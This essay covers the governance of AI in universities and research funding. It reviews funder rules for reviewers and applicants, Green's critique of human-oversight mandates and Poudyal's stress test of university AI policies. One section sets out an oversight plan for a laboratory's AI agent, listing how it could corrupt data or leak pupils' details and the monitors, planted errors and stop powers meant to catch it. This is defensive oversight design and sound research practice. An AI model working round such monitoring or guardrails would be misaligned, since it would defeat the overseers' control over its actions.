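Research funders worry most about reviewers who feed confidential proposals to chatbots and applicants who have chatbots write their proposals. In June 2023, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) banned its reviewers from using generative AI to analyse applications or write critiques. That December, the US National Science Foundation (NSF) barred reviewers from uploading any part of a proposal to AI tools it hadn't approved. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main British public funder, told its assessors in 2024 not to use generative AI in their assessments.

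Funders' rules for applicants differ more. The NSF encouraged applicants to disclose how they had used generative AI, and UKRI allowed its use with caution. In December 2023, the European Research Council accepted that many applicants use AI to search the literature or improve a text, but held them fully and solely responsible as authors. The NIH is stricter. Since September 2025, it has not counted an application, or a section of one, as the applicant's original ideas if AI substantially developed it.

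The NIH rule is hard to enforce because it doesn't define "substantially" and software for detecting AI text makes mistakes. The same policy limits each principal investigator to six applications a year, after one submitted more than 40 in a single round. This limit is probably the better safeguard, since the NIH can enforce it by counting applications.

The European Commission's non-binding guidelines on generative AI in research, first issued in 2024, advise researchers not to use such tools substantially in work that affects other people's careers, such as peer review and evaluating proposals. The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journal editors and publishers, said in 2023 that an AI tool cannot be an author because it cannot take responsibility for the work, declare a conflict of interest or manage copyright. Authors who use one should disclose how, and are responsible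 for everything in the paper.

Funders revise these rules often, so applicants need to check the terms of each call. In general, the rules establish who is accountable but leave oversight to the researcher. COPE's position establishes whom an editor should question about a false result, but doesn't require anyone to have rerun the analysis. A supervisor who signs off on 40 pages in one evening meets the authorship rule as fully as one who spends a week on them, provided both disclose the AI's part.

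### Green's objection

Legal scholars have doubted for some time that requiring human oversight produces any. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies on governments' use of algorithms. Some restricted decisions made without a person, some required that a person be able to overrule the algorithm, and some required that the person's involvement be meaningful. Green concluded that the policies wrongly assume people can do the oversight assigned to them. The evidence suggests that they mostly can't. They fail to tell good advice from bad, and may introduce errors and biases of their own.

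He thinks this makes the policies worse than useless. They let an agency justify adopting a faulty algorithm on the ground that someone is watching it, and later let the agency and the supplier shift the blame to that person. He proposes reversing the burden of proof. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all, and show evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public could then review and reject the plan before it took effect.

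Most of the laboratory evidence supports a weaker form of his premise. The dermatologists kept most of their right answers when the AI was wrong, so people can evidently provide some oversight. But a legislator can't know in advance how much, because it depends on the task, the person overseeing and the time available.

Gaube and colleagues argue for keeping the duty. They regard oversight as one layer of protection against risks that technical safeguards can't remove, and agree that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of control. But they judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe, which a university can measure. They also count simpler tasks as oversight, such as taking over when a system fails. The head of admissions could do that even if she were poor at spotting errors in the ranking.

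A legal duty also gives her something to bargain with. A manager who wants to cut her 20 hours to five has to consider whether a regulator would still count five hours as the necessary support. If legislators simply removed the duty, universities would probably keep buying ranking systems and spend less on people to check them. Green's proposal avoids this, but it would slow adoption, and a small institution may struggle to produce the evidence.

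The two positions are compatible in practice. Before buying the system, the university could run it on last year's applications, plant 60 errors in the ranking and see how many the admissions staff find in the time they would have on the job. If they found 15, the rate would be 25 per cent, below the break-even rate of just over 35 per cent in the earlier illustration, and the university should give them more time or do without the system. The AI Act doesn't require the university to run this test, but it would be good evidence that the people assigned to oversight are competent and properly supported.

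The duties in Articles 14 and 26 haven't started, so nobody can yet observe how universities comply with them. The detector cases at Australian Catholic University suggest that a written rule is a poor guide to what universities will do. The logs should provide better evidence from December 2027, because a regulator could use them to check how often staff changed a result, if the system records this and the regulator asks to see it.

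## University rules and who they put in charge

The AI Act requires universities to give oversight to competent people, but each university has to choose those people and write the procedures they follow. In *Stress-testing university AI governance*, Poudyal (2026) found that someone with an unfamiliar AI case usually could not tell from the public documents of five universities in Western Australia who would decide it and how.

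### How the stress test works

Poudyal collected 133 documents on topics such as assessment, research ethics, privacy, appeals and procurement, and finalized the collection before scoring anything. Poudyal then applied 15 scenarios to each university, for a total of 75 cases. The scenarios cover five activities, each at three levels of AI independence. In assistance, a person keeps control. In delegation, the AI carries out a limited task while a person sets the goals and reviews the result. In autonomous action, the AI has standing authority or works across several settings with little review as it acts.

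Each case receives a score from 0 to 3 on six criteria:

- **Scope:** whether the documents recognise this kind of actor, action, capability and setting
- **Authority:** whether they name someone to decide, with criteria, a process and a route for review
- **Coherence:** whether the rules are compatible with each other
- **Procedure:** whether an affected person can follow a series of steps
- **Safeguards:** whether the documents protect the rights at stake and address the risks
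- **Adaptation:** whether the university can notice a change and revise its rules

Poudyal doesn't add up the scores, because a good privacy rule can't make up for the lack of anyone with authority to decide. A case is "indeterminate" if authority scores 1 or less, or if scope, procedure or safeguards scores 0. It is "resolved" if the documents prescribe an answer and score 3 on those four criteria and at least 2 on coherence. The remaining route is structured discretion, in which a named authority decides by stated criteria, through a known procedure, and the decision can be reviewed. This requires scores of at least 2 for both authority and procedure.

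### One case, step by step

In one delegation scenario, an AI system openly attends a class in a student's place. Poudyal doesn't publish the six scores for any single case, so the table below uses an imaginary university and invented scores. Suppose a student with a hospital appointment sends an AI agent to an online seminar, where it takes notes and answers questions based on her reading.

| Criterion | What the documents provide | Score |
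|---|---|---|
| Scope | Attendance rules cover absence and AI rules cover assessed work, so they apply only by analogy | 1 |
| Authority | "Ask your course coordinator", with no grounds for saying yes or no | 1 |
| Coherence | The privacy and attendance rules are compatible | 2 |
| Procedure | The student can email the coordinator, but nothing explains what happens next | 1 |
| Safeguards | Classmates must consent to a recording, but no rule helps one who objects to the agent | 1 |
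| Adaptation | The university reviews its AI rules every year | 2 |

The case is indeterminate because authority scores 1. One coordinator might admit the agent and another might mark the student absent, and neither would have broken a rule.

The university could fix this without deciding whether agents belong in seminars. It could let the coordinator admit an agent if the student has a good reason to be away, her classmates agree and the seminar isn't assessed. The coordinator would have to answer within two days, and the student could appeal to the head of department. Authority would then score 3 and procedure at least 2, so the case would count as resolved through structured discretion even if scope stayed at 1.

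### What the test found

The documents prescribed an answer in six of the 75 cases and provided structured discretion in 14. The other 55 were indeterminate. The table shows how many of the five universities had either a prescribed answer or structured discretion for each scenario.

| Activity | Assistance | Delegation | Autonomous action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessment | Help with drafting: 2 | Producing assessed work: 4 | Completing a semester's work: 0 |
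| Representation | Private help in a lecture: 0 | Attending class for a student: 0 | Representing a student in an appeal: 0 |
| Group work | Helping a group: 4 | Delegated collaboration: 0 | Autonomous collaboration: 0 |
| Research | Summarising literature: 5 | Producing synthetic evidence: 0 | Autonomous research: 0 |
| University systems | Memory within one course: 5 | Profile across courses: 0 | Agent across several systems: 0 |
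| All | 16 of 25 | 4 of 25 | 0 of 25 |

(The 2 for help with drafting is what remains of the 16 after subtracting the other rows.)

All four delegation cases with a governed route concerned assessment, where universities already had detailed rules about whose work a student may hand in. More universities had a route for AI-produced work than for help with drafting, possibly because handing in an AI-written essay clearly breaks existing rules, while light help with a draft is harder to classify.

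The universities named a responsible role in every case. But in 50 of the 55 indeterminate cases, the documents didn't give that role adequate criteria or a process. The other five were near misses. Some of the 50 also had other faults, such as a missing safeguard (19 cases) or a procedural dead end (13), but none failed for those reasons alone. Appointing another responsible officer would therefore fix little unless the university also told that officer how to decide.

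This also means that the result depends heavily on whether authority gets a 1 or a 2, and Poudyal did all the scoring alone. In 30 of the 50 cases, authority was the only strict failure, so a more generous reader who gave it a 2 would have found none. Comparing these scores with a second coder's would show how much readers differ on that distinction.

The other main limit is that the test used only public documents. It may underrate a university that keeps its working procedures on an internal site, or one where a coordinator handles unusual requests sensibly without written criteria. It could also overrate a university that doesn't follow its own rules, which the cases at Australian Catholic University suggest can happen.

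The zero for autonomous action is less alarming than it looks, because Poudyal describes these scenarios as stress conditions, not forecasts, and rules written for chatbots were unlikely to cover an agent that argues a student's appeal. A single clause could settle several such cases, for example by barring agents from formal proceedings unless a named official approves.

### Who decides at different universities

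David Ebert, the University of Arizona's chief AI and data science officer, reports to the senior vice president for research and partnerships (University of Arizona, *David Ebert, PhD*). His office, which he calls "a service organization" (Klingler, 2026, *Q&A*), coordinates a campus AI plan that changes every semester. The Arizona Daily Star reports that a group of 49 faculty and staff is drafting guidelines on who decides how AI enters a class, course or degree, and that departments and colleges will apply them individually. On its website, the university describes the office's work as guidance, training and planning, and mentions no power to stop a use of AI or hear an appeal. But the office probably has considerable influence because it chooses which pilot projects get six months of help from its 25 staff.

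A committee of faculty, staff and students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology recommended that every course post an AI policy, with a reason tied to what students should learn, rather than follow a uniform rule (MIT, 2026). Levy (2026), in *AI use policy and resources for instructors*, confirmed that there would be no institute-wide requirements that autumn. Instructors may choose from four policies: unrestricted use, use as a support tool only, required use, and prohibition. The committee also proposed a permanent successor to handle strategy, monitoring, evaluation and policy coordination. These duties don't include stopping a use of AI or hearing appeals.

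Brown's provost has a larger part in the process. He appointed the committee that wrote Brown University's *Generative AI in Teaching and Learning (GAITL) Committee Final Report and Recommendations* (2026). An audit of about 3,000 syllabi found that more than half had no policy on generative AI, according to The Brown Daily Herald's *University report finds split AI adoption patterns, concerns of risks* (2026). A second committee drafts policy templates, the provost approves them, and instructors may adopt or adapt them, according to Brown University's *Committees and Reports*. The first committee recommended baseline rules for the whole university, with departments setting their own standards, but Brown planned to consult through the autumn on whether to have such a baseline. Brown surveyed students, but its committor membership lists show none, whereas MIT's committee had four student members.

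Elsewhere, each laboratory decides for itself. *Universities are failing this AI moment* (Blekhman, 2026) describes biology laboratories at the University of Chicago that use AI for almost everything and others that ban it. Georgia Tech has a more structured system. It keeps a central register of approved tools, and a named contact in each unit can approve others for use there.

Ethics boards and misconduct committees are older than any of these arrangements and have clearer powers. The table compares them. Where it lists no appeal body, a university's general complaints procedure may still apply.

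| Arrangement | Who decides | Criteria | Who can stop a use | Who hears appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chief AI officer (Arizona) | Departments and colleges | Guidelines still in draft | No power described for the AI office | No body named |
| Faculty committee (MIT) | Instructor | What the course should teach | Instructor, within the course | No body named |
| Committee and provost (Brown) | Instructor, with approved templates as a resource | The chosen template, from no AI to full integration | Instructor, within the course | No body named |
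| Local discretion (Chicago laboratories) | Principal investigator | Her own | Principal investigator | Usually nobody outside the laboratory |
| Ethics board (US) | The board | Federal rules on research with people | The board | The board itself, since officials can't approve what it refuses |
| Misconduct committee | The committee | The conduct code and its standard of evidence | Can punish a past use, but doesn't supervise the next one | The university's appeal body |

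By Poudyal's standard, the ethics board comes closest to structured discretion, while the new AI bodies mostly advise. But an ethics board reviews only research on people, so it would review the study of pupils' reading scores but not an AI agent that designs new materials. Misconduct committees usually act after a complaint, and their standards of evidence matter. MIT says its Committee on Discipline, for example, doesn't consider a detector's output sufficient evidence by itself.

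### Approving a system again after an update

A university can lose control of a tool when the tool changes, even if it has put the right person in charge. In Internet Policy Review, Poudyal describes a hypothetical feedback tool and argues that it would need new academic approval if an update let it propose grades, because a grade can decide whether a student progresses.

Three kinds of change would trigger a review:

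- The tool moves from feedback to grading.
- Its role in misconduct decisions changes.
- People step in at a later point than before.

The academic official with authority over assessment would decide whether the old approval still holds. Technical and purchasing staff would supply evidence about the change, and students could point out possible harms. Similarly, the AI Act requires suppliers' high-risk systems to undergo a new assessment after a substantial modification.

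Existing reviews may miss such changes. At the University of Alabama, review focuses on "initial acquisition and higher risk uses", according to its *New policy, website offer campus guidance on generative AI*. Under a policy like this, an approved marking tool might change without anyone reviewing it again.

Suppliers may update their models too often for a committee to review every change. *AI Governance and Review* explains that the University of North Texas System already sorts new uses into a lighter and a fuller review. The university system could do the same with updates.

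A harder problem is that the three triggers can miss a change in the marks. An update might leave the tool's purpose alone but make it give short essays higher marks. A department could check by running 100 stored scripts through both versions. If the differences between the two marks had a standard deviation of eight points, the average difference would be accurate to within about 1.6 points, so a shift of two points would probably be real. The test could still miss a change that affected only a few scripts, such as those by non-native speakers, unless the department included enough of them. The department would also need a contract that requires the supplier to announce updates and lets the university keep the old version until the test is done.

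### An oversight plan for a laboratory's AI agent

Gaube and colleagues offer a template for recording how oversight of a particular AI system works. The first part describes the task, the system, its users and their organisation. The second part covers who oversees the system, what tools they have, and how they monitor it, assess risks, make decisions and intervene. It has separate entries for real-time, systemic and compliance oversight.

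Suppose the laboratory behind the reading study gives an AI agent standing access to its server, which holds test scores and personal details for pupils at 30 schools. Every night the agent cleans new files and runs analyses. It might drop the wrong pupils, overwrite original scores or send personal data to an outside service. Under the University of St. Thomas' *University Artificial Intelligence (AI) Tiers*, such an agent would need human approval and could take only limited actions by itself. The table shows one way to fill in the main entries.

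| | Real-time | Systemic | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overseer | A postdoctoral researcher | The department's data specialist | A research integrity officer from outside the project |
| Information | A morning list of exclusions, deletions and outside connections, with the code | Monthly error counts and a record of model updates | The ethics approval, the agreements with schools and the access log |
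| Time | 30 minutes each working day | Four hours a month | One day a quarter |
| Power to stop | Suspends the agent or rejects a result | Withdraws it from a type of task | Revokes its access to the server |
| Escalation | To the specialist, the same day, if an error affects several analyses | To the integrity officer, if personal data has leaked or a published result is wrong | To the ethics board and the data protection officer |
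| Audit | Records a reason for each approval or rejection | Reruns ten analyses a month and plants known errors | Checks that the logs are complete and the stop works |

If the agent takes 400 actions a night, the postdoc has less than five seconds for each, so somebody has to decide which ones she sees. Gaube and colleagues distinguish between having information, noticing it and interpreting it correctly. She could have a list of 90 excluded pupils, for example, and might not realise that most of them were weak readers.

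The postdoc is also asleep while the agent works overnight, so a stop button is of little use. Gaube and colleagues suggest that some AI systems may need guardrails before anyone deploys them. The laboratory could remove names from the agent's copy of the data, make the original scores read-only and block outside connections. It could also hold all results in a separate folder until the postdoc releases them.

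The plan names only one real-time overseer because sharing the role could blur responsibility. Gaube and colleagues identified this risk when they applied the template to hiring, with two designated overseers. The laboratory needs a deputy for holidays, but the plan should specify exactly when the deputy takes over.

Over a year of 220 working days, this plan takes about 190 hours, so an agent that saves the laboratory 100 hours isn't worth having unless it also improves the research. About 80 of the 190 hours would come from people the laboratory doesn't employ, and their managers would have to agree. Gaube and colleagues tried the template in four fields and found that it revealed overlooked risks, but they haven't shown that it reduces errors. The table can also go out of date quickly. If the postdoc's contract ends in June and nobody replaces her, it will still list her as an overseer.

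### Central rules and academic freedom

The best argument for local decisions is that AI affects each discipline differently. MIT gives the examples of a poetry seminar, a course on mathematical proof and an architecture studio, and warns that a uniform rule would be too strict for some courses and too loose for others. A central office is poorly placed to judge whether AI-written code defeats the purpose of an assignment. A broad ban could also stop a researcher from using a sound method, and academic freedom is meant to prevent such interference.

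Blekhman argues for more central guidance because the risks from one laboratory spread beyond it. One of his examples of incoherence is that Chicago gave everyone access to an LLM while its core social science courses banned AI. A university can reasonably provide a tool that some courses have good reason to exclude, so this example is weaker than it looks. His complaint that universities act too slowly is stronger, since MIT's committee took about eight months to report and models can change substantially within a semester.

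A sensible division depends on who would be harmed. The pupils whose scores are on the server have no say in the laboratory's habits, so a central rule on personal data is no more intrusive than an ethics board. Whether students may use AI to plan an essay is better left to their teachers. The University of Alabama's policy similarly covers data, contracts and connections to university systems but "does not dictate classroom use", according to the university's *Frequently Asked Questions*. But contracts can still shape teaching, because a university that approves only one chatbot limits what every course can do. MIT advises against committing to a single commercial provider.

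It also matters who writes the central rules. Valenzuela (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Academic Professions*, calls for oversight committees with real power and for the defence of academic freedom, which are compatible if academics help run the committees. The University of California, Riverside has an AI council shared by its Academic Senate and administration, as a letter by Barish (2026) shows. Under the AAUP's principles, which give the faculty primary responsibility for teaching and research, a joint council has a better claim to set academic rules than a chief AI officer acting alone. A majority of colleagues can still be wrong about an unfamiliar method, so researchers need a way to appeal.

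Some decisions don't fit this division. MIT reports that some instructors were considering using AI agents as research assistants instead of hiring undergraduates. The principal investigator normally decides how to staff a laboratory, and an agent may be faster and cheaper than a student. But if many laboratories choose agents, students lose positions in which they learn to do research, even though no single laboratory caused the loss. MIT wants to preserve and ideally expand undergraduate research, but doesn't propose a limit on agents. A department could require every laboratory that uses agents to keep some positions for students, though this would restrict a principal investigator more than a rule about essays restricts an instructor.
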